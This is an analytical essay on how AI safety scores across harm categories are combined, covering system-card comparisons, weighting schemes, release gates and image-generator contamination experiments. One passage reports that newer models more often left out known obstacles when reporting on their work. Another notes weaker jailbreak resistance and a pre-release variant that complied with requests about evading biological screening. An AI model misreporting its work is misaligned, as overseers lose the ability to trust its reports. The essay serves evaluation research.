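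Outsiders don't have that access, but they sometimes find problems that the developer has missed or not yet fixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of one kind of harm, biological misuse, on a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio received access on October 26 and tested an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. The variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, though earlier models had refused them in the same setup. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

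The fault would not necessarily have reached users, because versions with all the safeguards switched on had refused the requests throughout. SecureBio found it by testing one narrow category, and the whole exchange took less than three weeks. If the same requests had been a small part of a broad safety score, hardly anyone would have noticed the fault.

### Later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) gives an average along with a list of exceptions. On average, GPT-5.3 Instant scored above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant. It did worse than both on sexual content, and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tested the model with real users, and that it would look into the discrepancy. A reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the model fell between its two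 predecessors on sexual content.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares a new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5 and several older models. OpenAI found that the new models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore (graphic or gratuitously bloody content), where Sol scored 70.8%, down from 80.0% for GPT-5.5. The mean of the eight categories hardly changed, from 93.1% to 93.0%, because scores for extremism, self-harm and sexual content involving minors each rose by about three points or more.

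The gore test probably used only 65 conversations, since all seven models' scores are multiples of 1/65. If so, GPT-5.5 and Sol differ by six replies. The two smaller models released with Sol scored even lower, at 60.0% and 58.5%, so Sol's lower score is less likely to be bad luck.

The next update, in August, replaced the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares a new version of Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and reports significant losses in two categories, gore and sexual content. OpenAI again describes separate remedies. A filter outside the model is meant to stop graphic erotic text from reaching any user. For gore, OpenAI mentions only extra restrictions for users it believes to be under 18.

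The table below shows five of the comparisons that the published scores allow between a new model and an earlier one.

| New model | Predecessor | Mean before | Mean after | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | 88.5% | 88.3% | Mental health, 21.8 | Harassment, 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.2% | 91.6% | Mental health, 11.2 | Hate, 9.5 |
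| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 86.9% | 94.5% | Mental health, 23.1 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | 93.1% | 93.0% | Extremism, 3.7 | Gore, 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | 94.2% | 92.2% | Hate, 1.7 | Gore, 6.2 |

In three of the five comparisons, the mean moved by less than one point while at least one category fell by six to ten points. Of the five new models, only GPT-5.2 Thinking is what economists call a Pareto improvement, meaning it is better in some categories and worse in none. Its average improves however the categories are weighted, so the average isn't misleading. Whether the other four models improve on average depends on the weights chosen.

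These figures all come from deliberately difficult conversations, but opposite changes also cancelled out in an OpenAI test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. From the results, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content on average, but sexual violations rose by 40%, from 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, and bad responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

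The evidence for these two changes is fairly weak, since OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for testing many categories at once. It is still a useful addition to the difficult test, where Sol's score for sexual content improved slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%. A category can evidently get safer on hard cases while getting less safe in everyday use.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) returned to a broad summary, reporting that GPT-6 Astra performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. In a separate test with requests that combine text and images, OpenAI reported a regression on hate that it said was not statistically significant. "On par" can therefore include a lower score if the difference could be due to chance.

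OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays its main findings, which again include exceptions to a general result. Both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had also found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted what they refuse.

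### Comparing scores from different cards

OpenAI advises against combining these tables into a history of each category, because policies, graders and test conversations change over time, and scores from other cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable". OpenAI also keeps updating older models after launch and tests the latest version.

The same model's score in a category can differ widely between evaluations. In December 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 Thinking 93.0% for violence. In July 2026, after renaming the category "gore", it gave the same model 80.0%, although it described the new name as only a change of label. Comparing GPT-5.2 Thinking's December violence score (95.3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol's July gore score gives a drop of 24.5 points. In the July table, which includes both models, the drop is 16.9 points.

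Averages have the same problem. In the December scores, GPT-5.2 Instant had a slightly lower mean than GPT-5.1 Instant. Three months later, OpenAI placed GPT-5.3 Instant between the two on average, with GPT-5.2 Instant now ahead of GPT-5.1 Instant. New versions of the models, different test conversations or a different way of averaging could each explain the reversal.

Readers can see a longer trend only when one table covers several releases, as the July table does. From GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for hate rose from 80.8% to 98.2%, while the score for gore fell from 80.0% to 70.8%. The mean of the eight categories rose by 1.4 points, which hides both the large rise for hate and the fall for gore.

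### Objections to long tables

Few people read long tables. In the August update alone, OpenAI published 120 scores in four tables of harm categories. Mowshowitz, who goes through the cards in far more detail than most customers would, says he tries to skip the parts that look as expected.

A table can be useful even if only a few people read it, because they can tell everyone else what they find. Anyone who checks the row for hate can see what happened to GPT-5.2 Instant, which can't be recovered from a mean. But readers can miss a regression in a long table under a reassuring sentence almost as easily as in an average, so the summary has to name the categories that got worse, as the August update does in two sentences.

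Another objection is that the categories overlap. A racist insult aimed at a particular person is both hate and harassment, so a model that becomes more willing to write such insults will seem to have two problems when it has one. OpenAI accepted this point in July 2026 when it merged the two categories to remove duplicates.

Overlap between categories distorts an average more than a table. If hate and harassment in the GPT-5.2 Instant results are merged into one category, scored at the midpoint of the two, the mean rises by 0.2 points, from 92.7% to 92.9%, instead of falling by 0.6, even though the model's replies are the same. In the table, the merged category still shows a loss of 8.1 points.

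Evaluators also have to decide how finely to divide harms, because each category's score is itself an average. GPT-5.2 Instant's score for sexual content rose by one point even though the model had become more willing to write some kinds of sexual text. In the August update, the self-harm score barely changed on the standard test, going from 93.7% to 93.4%. In long simulated conversations with a difficult user, the score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a drop OpenAI considered statistically significant.

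Harm categories can always be divided further, but a reasonable limit is to report two kinds of output separately only if they harm different people or a developer would respond to them differently. By that standard, OpenAI had good reason to start reporting separate scores for users under 18, who have their own content rules and protections. On sexual content, Sol's score fell from 97.0% to 91.4% on the general test but rose from 96.2% to 97.1% on the test for minors, although the rise was not statistically significant.

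### Choosing a convenient row

With eleven results, people can cite whichever one supports their view. A critic of GPT-5.2 Instant can cite the result for hate, and its developer can cite the one for mental health. OpenAI's summary did something like this when it named three improved categories and left out the two that worsened most.

An overall score with a formula fixed in advance avoids this problem. But if the complete table is published, anyone can easily expose a selective quotation by citing the other rows.

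The choice of which earlier model to compare against can matter as much as the choice of category. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant. It did better than the August 2025 version in all 13 categories, but worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI published both comparisons, so readers could see that the improvement in every category depended on using the older version.

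## The case for a weighted score or a worst-category rule

A complete table shows which harms became more common and which became rarer, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. A third view is that evaluators should combine the categories using an explicit rule for how much each harm matters. The rule can be a weighted average or the score of the worst category. GPT-5.2 Instant comes out safer than GPT-5.1 Instant under some rules and less safe under others.

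### Equal weights and standardised rates

Write aₖ for the safety score in category k, which is 1 minus the category rate. A weighted score is

A = Σ wₖaₖ

where the weights add up to 1. The weights work as exchange rates. If hate has twice the weight of nudity, a loss of one point on hate cancels a gain of two points on nudity.

Equal weights, wₖ = 1/K for K categories, treat a percentage point of harmful output as equally bad in every category. They also depend on how the evaluator divides harms into categories. Splitting nudity into partial and full nudity would double its combined weight relative to every other category.

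A standardised rate, Σ wₖrₖ, uses the same fixed weights for every model, whatever mix of prompts each model received. In the earlier example, with a weight of one half for each category, the standardised rate falls from 25.0% for release A to 21.5% for release B, which matches the improvement on both nudity and hate. The evaluator still has to choose the weights.

### Weights by severity

Severity weights are wₖ = sₖ / Σsⱼ, where sₖ is the average damage from one harmful output in category k. Using them requires assuming that damage can be measured on a ratio scale, so that a harm with eight times the weight of another is eight times as bad.

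Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on medical consultations and weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, and a harm counted as severe only if all three agreed, because such labels are noisy. The team tried a grid of multipliers and chose the lowest ones at which a small change hardly altered the models' ranking. This keeps the ranking stable but is not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

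*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific requests, rates the severity of each request from 1 to 5. It multiplies that rating by a factor between ¼ and 1, based on how workable and how new the information in the reply is, and scores a refusal as zero. A nearly useless reply to a request at level 5 therefore scores 1.25, more than the 1.0 for a complete answer to a request at level 1. That ordering is right only if level 5 is about five times as bad as level 1.

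*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores the overall risk of a reply as the highest severity found in any category. On its scale, telling a patient to stop taking insulin has a severity of 5, and suggesting a saline rinse has a severity of 1. It uses the highest severity because severity is "ordinal, not additive", meaning the levels rank harms but don't measure the distance between them. It separately counts the risk categories in each reply.

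### Frequency and the idea of risk

Frequency weights are wₖ = pₖ / Σpⱼ, where pₖ is the share of real requests that fall in category k. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 15.2% of test requests for sexual content and 2.2% of those about self-harm, a sevenfold difference. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were also about 120 times as common. By the proposed formula, unrefused sexual requests would make up about 9 in every 1,000 queries and unrefused self-harm requests about 1 in 100,000. (The review prints a lower figure for sexual content, 1.2 in 1,000, which does not follow from its formula.)

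In that example, weighting the four categories by frequency alone would give sexual content 86% of the score and self-harm less than 1%, which repeats the problem of swamping. Safety engineers avoid this problem by defining risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and severity, so a rare harm can still dominate if it is severe enough. For harm categories, this means making each weight wₖ proportional to the category's likelihood times its severity, pₖsₖ.

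The review found that few benchmarks do anything similar. Of the 210 it covered, 79% rely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The review recommends borrowing probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, along with the uncertainty. It also suggests adding safety margins for whatever the tests do not cover, as engineers do.

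The review's worked example uses GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark's copyright requests. It assumes that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million requests a year, that about 1% of real requests are relevant attacks, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and that average damages are about $31,600. Expected damages are then roughly $14,000 a year. At the same failure rate, they rise to about $1.3 million under the review's high-severity assumption of $2.9 million per case.

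Weighting a score by usage can also change what it measures. The review includes a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, for which experts assigned severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to four levels of clinical urgency. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for Sol, mainly because the calculation attributed 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The burden would be more useful to a health agency deciding where to intervene, and the rate to a parent choosing a chatbot.

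### The geometric mean and the minimum

A weighted average lets a large enough gain make up for any loss. The geometric mean makes this harder by multiplying the scores:

G = Π aₖ^wₖ

It assumes that proportional changes matter. If one category's score falls by half, the score of another category with the same weight has to double to make up for it.

The best-known index of this kind is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) calculates Benin's value from indices of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.515, slightly below the ordinary mean of 0.525, because education is much lower than the other two.

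The index used an ordinary mean until 2010. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute, agrees that the old formula let strength in one dimension offset weakness in another too easily, but objects that the new one sharply lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that any index combining income with life expectancy implicitly puts a price on a year of life. The official reports had never discussed that price, and the new formula lowered it further. A more complex formula can therefore hide a value judgement as well as a simple average can.

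For AI models, the geometric mean has to use safety scores, not harm rates. A harm rate of 0% in one category would make the geometric mean of the harm rates zero, however bad the other categories were. Both GPT Instant models have a rate of 0% for personal data. When safety scores are close to 100%, the geometric mean is almost the same as an ordinary average, so it does little to stop strong categories from hiding a weak one.

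With the minimum, M = min aₖ, a high score in one category cannot make up for a low score in another. This rule assumes that only the worst category matters and that a score of 80% means the same thing in each. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) scores AI companies on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. By average score, xAI is just ahead of Z.ai (59.6 to 59.3), and Google is ahead of Alibaba (50.9 to 48.3). But by lowest score, Z.ai is ahead of xAI (48.1 to 41.4), and Alibaba is ahead of Google (39.1 to 37.4).

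The dashboard's worst-case setting takes a model's lowest score on each test item across several rewordings and simulated situations, then averages these scores over all items. This lowers the scores of the 18 models tested by 14 to 37 points. The setting exposes models that respond worse when a request is put differently. A minimum over categories would instead show which models are weak on a particular harm.

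An evaluation can use a weighted score for one purpose and a worst-category rule for another. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) scores medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions of harm. It ranks the answers by a weighted average of the seven scores, but counts an answer as critical if any one score reaches 0.4. An answer that scores 0.4 on one dimension and 0 on the rest is therefore critical, while one that scores 0.39 on all seven is not, even though its average is much higher.

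### Release gates

A release gate compares each category with its own past. The new model passes only if

a′ₖ − aₖ ≥ −εₖ for every category k

where a′ₖ is the new score and εₖ is the largest loss that the evaluator will tolerate. Since a hard category competes only with itself, the gate doesn't need equally difficult tests. It does assume that the old model was acceptable, and its value judgements lie in the margins.

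The gate also needs a rule for uncertain results. An evaluator can either block a release only when the data show an excessive loss, or allow it only when the data rule one out. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated an update that lost 2.2 points in one of 32 categories when the limit was 2 points, with 512 test items per category. The first rule let the update through in 99.7% of trials, and the second in 2.6%. The first rule becomes more lenient as the data get noisier, because losses are harder to detect.

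Requiring positive evidence takes a lot of test data. Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of 3 points. The strict gate kept the old model every time, even in an experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. Their general formula implies that a new model identical to the old one would need about 31,000 prompts in each of eleven categories to have an 80% chance of passing with that margin. The formula is cautious and sharper tests need fewer prompts, but a few hundred per category would rarely be enough.

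With smaller tests, a gate has to trade missed regressions against false alarms. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated gates with a 3-point margin and 20 to 200 test items. A simple comparison of pass rates let through 29% to 42% of the candidates that had got worse. A statistical gate let through 22% to 35%, but it blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged candidates or sent them for human review.

Small tolerated losses can also add up. Five releases that each lose 2 points would all pass a 2-point gate and leave the category 10 points worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model or keeping a running total of the losses. They also note that a model can pass in every category and still have a lower average than before, so an evaluator who wants overall improvement must also require the average to rise.

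### The verdicts on GPT-5.2 Instant

The table below applies these rules to the eleven scores OpenAI published for each model. The severity weights use the 1:8:24 ratio from Wu and colleagues. For illustration, the table classes self-harm, mental health, extremism and sexual content involving minors as severe, ordinary sexual content as mild, and the other six categories as moderate.

| Rule | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Better model |
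|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92.2% | 91.6% | GPT-5.1 |
| Severity weights | 92.9% | 93.8% | GPT-5.2 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 92.0% | 91.3% | GPT-5.1 |
| Minimum | 83.6% (harassment) | 77.0% (harassment) | GPT-5.1 |
| Gate with a 3-point margin | Stays in place | Fails on hate and harassment | GPT-5.1 |

GPT-5.2 Instant comes out ahead only under the severity weights, which give mental health, its largest gain, three times as much weight as hate and harassment, its largest losses. It would be behind by 0.4 points if mental health counted as moderate, or by 0.2 points if hate counted as severe. With the original grouping and a milder ratio of 1:2:3, the models would be practically level.

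In general, GPT-5.2 Instant wins when Σ wₖΔaₖ is above zero, that is, when its weighted gains exceed its weighted losses. Suppose mental health, where it gained 11.2 points, has m times the weight of each other category and the other ten have equal weights. The changes in those ten add up to −17.4 points, so the condition is

11.2m − 17.4 > 0

The comparison reverses in favor of GPT-5.2 Instant when m exceeds 1.55, which raises mental health's share of the total weight from 9.1% to 13.4%. It also reverses if hate and harassment each count less than about 0.61 times as much as each of the other nine categories.

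### Disagreement about the weights

Every combined score has weights, whether or not anyone chose them. Any set of weights is open to challenge, and a developer could choose ones that favour its new model. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building such scores, says that compromises are unavoidable and that it is essential to make them transparent.

Evaluators can also publish the range of weights over which the verdict holds. GPT-5.2 Instant's losses add up to 21.6 points and its gains to 15.4. Even if every category that improved had the same high weight and every category that got worse had the same low one, the high weight would have to be 1.4 times the low one (21.6 / 15.4) for the gains to outweigh the losses. GPT-5.1 Instant therefore stays ahead as long as no category counts more than 1.4 times as much as any other. This range is narrow,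 and many reasonable people would choose weights outside it.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) similarly proposes that measurements of general intelligence in AI report an equal-weight score next to a weighted one, with a band showing how the weighted score changes as its main assumption varies. Emmerson and colleagues instead give readers a slider that sets how much a model's capability counts against it. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, understanding of the weights averaged 3.67 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the basic meaning of the scores. A report would probably help more readers by stating the point at which the verdict flips than by asking them to find it.

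If reasonable weights lie on both sides of that point, as they do for GPT-5.2 Instant, publishing the range will not show which model is safer. It is then accurate to report that neither model is safer overall, and that the choice between them depends on how much one cares about mental health compared with hate and harassment.

### Noise and merged categories

The minimum needs no weights, but it is sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true safety score is 90% in each of eleven categories, and an evaluator tests each with 100 prompts. The lowest measured score will average about 85%. With only three categories, the lowest score would average about 87.5%. A developer that tests more kinds of harm will therefore look less safe, even with an identical model.

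A minimum score can also depend mostly on the hardest test. In Contreras's study, nearly every model did badly on privacy and impersonation, so a minimum would have ranked the models largely on that one domain. Dividing each category's harm rate by a reference model's, as AILuminate does for its overall grade, would reduce this problem. A rule based on the largest regression avoids it by using only changes in the scores.

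Developers can improve either measure by merging categories. Merging hate and harassment, as described earlier, would raise GPT-5.2 Instant's minimum from 77.0% to 78.6% and shrink its largest loss from 9.5 to 8.1 points. A merger can be justified, but a developer whose release depends on the minimum also has an incentive to merge categories just to raise it.

The remedy is to set the categories, margins and number of prompts before the test. Zhang and colleagues require this for their gate and apply the same rule to the choice of model. When they tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, at least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%.

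### Limits outside the score

Some harms may not belong in an average. Few people would accept more sexual images of children in return for less gore, however large the reduction. With any ordinary weight, a large enough drop in gore would offset the increase. The alternative is to set a limit on such a harm that a model has to meet before anyone calculates its score. Google's separate launch thresholds for child safety work this way.

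*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same order for AI agents, first setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, then looking for the most useful system within them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes separate gates so that a system "cannot compensate for low control by high accuracy". Some published benchmarks already have such rules. Solanke's catalogue includes lexicographic scores, which compare models on the most important criterion first and use the next one only to break ties.

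A limit on the harm rate for sexual content involving minors could have changed the decision to release GPT-5.2 Instant. The rate in that category rose from 4.3% to 6.5% on OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations. A rule against any increase would have blocked the release however much the model improved on mental health, unless OpenAI could show that the rise was noise. Without that exception, the rule would also block about half of all releases in which nothing had changed, because scores vary by chance.

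A cap on the rate itself is more practical, but it requires large tests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives 0.1% as an example of a cap on catastrophic events in high-risk scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Choosing 0.1% rather than 0.01% is again a judgement about how much harm to accept. Each additional cap also makes it more likely that a model that is safer in most respects will fail one of them, so the list of capped categories has to be short.

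## Do harm categories respond differently to the same training data?

Weights and worst-category rules matter only if harm categories can change by different amounts. Image generators are a good way to test this because researchers can change the pictures a model learns from and count each kind of harmful image it produces. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model design on sets of pictures with different levels of contamination, the share of pictures that a judge labels unsafe. A small amount of contamination produced much more nudity but had no detectable effect on hate or self-harm.

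### One model, several training sets

Friedrich and colleagues trained four versions of PRX, an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters. Their starting dataset held 7.94 million pictures from other AI generators, of which LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 (1.2%) unsafe. They trained one version on the whole dataset and another on the dataset without the unsafe pictures. For the other two, they added copies of the unsafe pictures until these made up 5% and 9.6% of the dataset. All other settings stayed the same, and each version generated one image for each of the same 10,000 prompts.

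| Contamination | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The pooled harm rate rises with contamination and then levels off. On safe prompts, the rate stays near 1%, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to errors by the judge. Testing these models only on safe prompts would show no difference between them.

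Three other judges ranked the models with 0%, 1.2% and 5% contamination in the same order. The effect depends more on the proportion of unsafe pictures than on their number. The full set contained 96,000 unsafe pictures, or 1.2%, and gave a pooled rate of 20.6%. When the same 96,000 pictures went into a set of only one million, contamination rose to 9.6% and the pooled rate to 26.2%. A set of one million with 12,000 unsafe pictures, also 1.2%, gave a rate of 21.5%, which was not significantly different from the full set's.

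Training involves chance, so a second run can give a different result. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the models with 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% contamination from a different random starting point, and the pooled rates changed by no more than 0.4 points. Rates varied more in a larger set of reruns, which covered 25 combinations of training and image generation seeds. The uncontaminated model's rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. (In the published grid, the first row repeats the first column, so some of these figures may be misprints.) The uncontaminated model's average of 17.7% was still clearly lower than the 21.8% for the model with 1.2% contamination.

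### The results by category

Friedrich and colleagues also report the share of all 10,000 images that the judge assigned to each category. The second column below shows how the 96,000 unsafe images in the original training set divide among the categories.

| Category | Share of unsafe training pictures | Rate at 0% | Rate at 1.2% | Rate at 5% | Rate at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or substance abuse | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
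| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.06% | 5.07% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 6.42% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.70% | 3.88% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.99% | 1.21% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.77% | 1.99% |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.28% | 2.29% |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.70% | 0.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.82% | 0.60% |

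As contamination increased from 0% to 1.2%, the nudity rate rose from 2.71% to 4.54%, accounting for 1.8 points of the pooled rate's 4.1-point increase. The rates for hate, self-harm and disasters fell slightly. The categories appear to move in opposite directions, but the falls are too small to establish that.

The hate count fell from 57 images to 45. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, so the standard error of the difference is √(57 + 45), or about 10 images (0.10 points). The fall of 12 images is 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large in almost a quarter of comparisons. The falls in self-harm (23 to 18 images) and disasters (140 to 131) are even easier to explain by chance. Nudity rose by 183 images, nearly seven standard errors.

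The experiment shows that the categories responded unequally, but it does not show that any improved with contamination. At 9.6% contamination, all nine rates were higher than at 0%, although the rise in criminal planning, from 36 images to 53, could be due to chance.

Filtering out every picture the judge had flagged lowered the pooled rate from 20.6% to 16.6% and the nudity rate by two fifths, with no detectable benefit for hate or self-harm. A developer who saw only the pooled rate would get the impression that filtering had made the model safer in general.

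### Why the most common unsafe pictures matter less

Weapons make up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but added 0.8 points to the pooled rate at 1.2% contamination, while nudity makes up 27.9% and added 1.8 points. For each 10,000 unsafe pictures in the training set, the nudity rate rose about three times as much as the weapons rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a category's share of the unsafe pictures does not predict its effect, and that developers should set filtering priorities by category instead of by volume alone.

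One likely reason is that the model can learn to draw weapons without unsafe examples, because knives and guns also appear in pictures that a judge would consider safe, such as cookery photographs and museum displays. Even the model trained without flagged pictures produced weapons images for 2.92% of the prompts, a higher rate than for any other category except violence. The rate stopped rising at about 3.7%, even when the training set contained more pictures of weapons. Friedrich and colleagues similarly suspect that their uncontaminated model produces unsafe images by combining harmless elements.

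The four categories with the largest shares of unsafe pictures are also the four whose rates rose most at 1.2% contamination, so the claim that shares do not predict effects is too strong. The four rank differently by share than by increase, but the shares separate the categories whose rates rose substantially from those whose rates hardly moved.

The amount of training data may also explain much of the difference between nudity and self-harm. At 1.2% contamination, the training set of nearly eight million pictures included about 27,000 unsafe pictures of nudity, about 3,000 of hate and about 200 of self-harm. For self-harm, that is almost the same as including none.

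The more contaminated sets had a different mix of categories because Friedrich and colleagues drew the extra copies equally from all nine. Each category gained roughly 35,000 pictures as contamination rose from 1.2% to 5%. The next table compares the two steps.

| Category | Unsafe pictures added, 0% to 1.2% | Change in rate (points) | Copies added, 1.2% to 5% | Change in rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
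| Weapons or substance abuse | 36,000 | +0.80 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Nudity | 26,800 | +1.83 | 35,000 | +0.52 |
| Violence | 13,700 | +0.49 | 35,000 | +0.95 |
| Sexual content | 13,200 | +0.81 | 35,000 | +0.50 |
| Hate | 3,100 | −0.12 | 35,000 | +0.54 |
| Animal cruelty | 1,500 | +0.35 | 35,000 | +0.42 |
| Disasters | 800 | −0.09 | 35,000 | +0.97 |
| Criminal planning | 700 | +0.04 | 35,000 | +0.30 |
| Self-harm | 200 | −0.05 | 35,000 | +0.64 |

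When every category received the same number of additional pictures, the rates for hate and self-harm rose about as much as the rate for nudity. The increases were more than four standard errors for hate and more than six for self-harm, well beyond chance. The additional nude pictures probably had less effect than they otherwise would have, because the model had already seen many. The extra pictures were also copies, and those for self-harm came from only about 200 originals, so each original appeared nearly 200 times on average. Still, the rates for hate and self-harm clearly respond to training data when there is enough of it.

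### Concrete harms and harms that depend on context

Friedrich and colleagues offer another explanation. A model learns to draw nudity or wounds from examples of them. Whether a picture conveys hate or humiliation depends more on how its parts relate to one another. A model trained on ordinary pictures could compose such a scene if it represented the prompt accurately enough. On this hypothesis, contamination should strongly affect visually concrete harms, while context-dependent harms should depend more on the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use.

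As evidence, they rank all seven models in their main experiment by contamination and compare this with the ranking by each category's results. The rank correlation is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1, for both nudity and sexual content. They find no significant correlation for hate or self-harm, but with only seven models, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.75 would not count as significant. Between the two extremes of contamination, hate images rose from 57 to 121, an increase of almost five standard errors.

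Whether hate and self-harm are less sensitive than nudity also depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Between 0% and 9.6% contamination, the nudity rate rose by 2.36 points, hate by 0.64 and self-harm by 0.37. The order reverses in relative terms, with the self-harm rate becoming 2.6 times as high, hate 2.1 times and nudity 1.9 times. Points are the right measure of how many more harmful images a model will produce on this test, but ratios are more informative about how strongly a rare harm responds.

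The best test of the hypothesis would be to add the same number of different pictures from one category at a time. Friedrich and colleagues did not do this, but they did replace the text encoder. With no contamination, the model's pooled rate was 16.6% with its usual encoder, T5-Gemma, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of the older encoder CLIP retrained to remove unsafe associations. The rate with CLIP itself was 14.7%, so about five points of the seven-point drop come from the safety training and the rest from switching from T5-Gemma to CLIP.

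If the hypothesis is right, SafeCLIP should reduce hate and self-harm more than nudity. Friedrich and colleagues published only totals for this comparison, so the published results can't be used to check this. They have released the images and labels to approved researchers, who could count the harmful images in each category without training another model. Even with SafeCLIP, 1.2% contamination raised the pooled rate by 3.4 points, so a safer encoder does not replace filtering.

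In another test, they found a single direction in the usual encoder's output that distinguishes unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it during image generation. The pooled rate did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after). If the encoder is responsible for the context-dependent harms, it does not produce them through a single removable direction. They did not publish category figures for this test either.

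### A category's rate and its share of unsafe images

A category's rate can rise while its share of the unsafe images falls. Violent images rose from 4.98% of all images at 0% contamination to 7.11% at 9.6% contamination, but their share of the unsafe images fell from 30% to 27% because the other categories together grew faster. Between 1.2% and 9.6% contamination, the rate for nudity rose from 4.54% to 5.07% while its share fell from 22% to 19%.

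Shares can also make an improvement look like a new problem. Suppose a generator produces 60 nude images and 10 self-harm images per 1,000 prompts, and a filter cuts these to 20 and 8. Self-harm images have become rarer, but their share of the unsafe images has doubled from 14% to 29%.

Friedrich and colleagues publish a chart of these shares alongside their table of rates. A reader who mistook the shares for rates would conclude that contamination makes a model generate violent images less often. Shares describe the mix of harms in the remaining harmful images, but only rates show whether a particular harm has become more common.

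### Seventeen models over three years

Friedrich and colleagues ran the same 10,000 prompts through 17 publicly used open-weight image generators, whose trained parameters anyone can download, released between October 2022 and early 2026. The pooled harm rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The rate for nudity stayed flat, while the rates for hate and self-harm rose most steeply. Each rate is a share of all images, not just harmful ones, so growth in the other categories does not explain the flat rate for nudity.

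A developer who monitored only nudity would have seen no deterioration in those three years. The rank correlation between release date and pooled rate is 0.58, so some newer models are safer than some older ones. The 17 models also differ in size, training data, encoder and safety measures, so the trend has several possible explanations.

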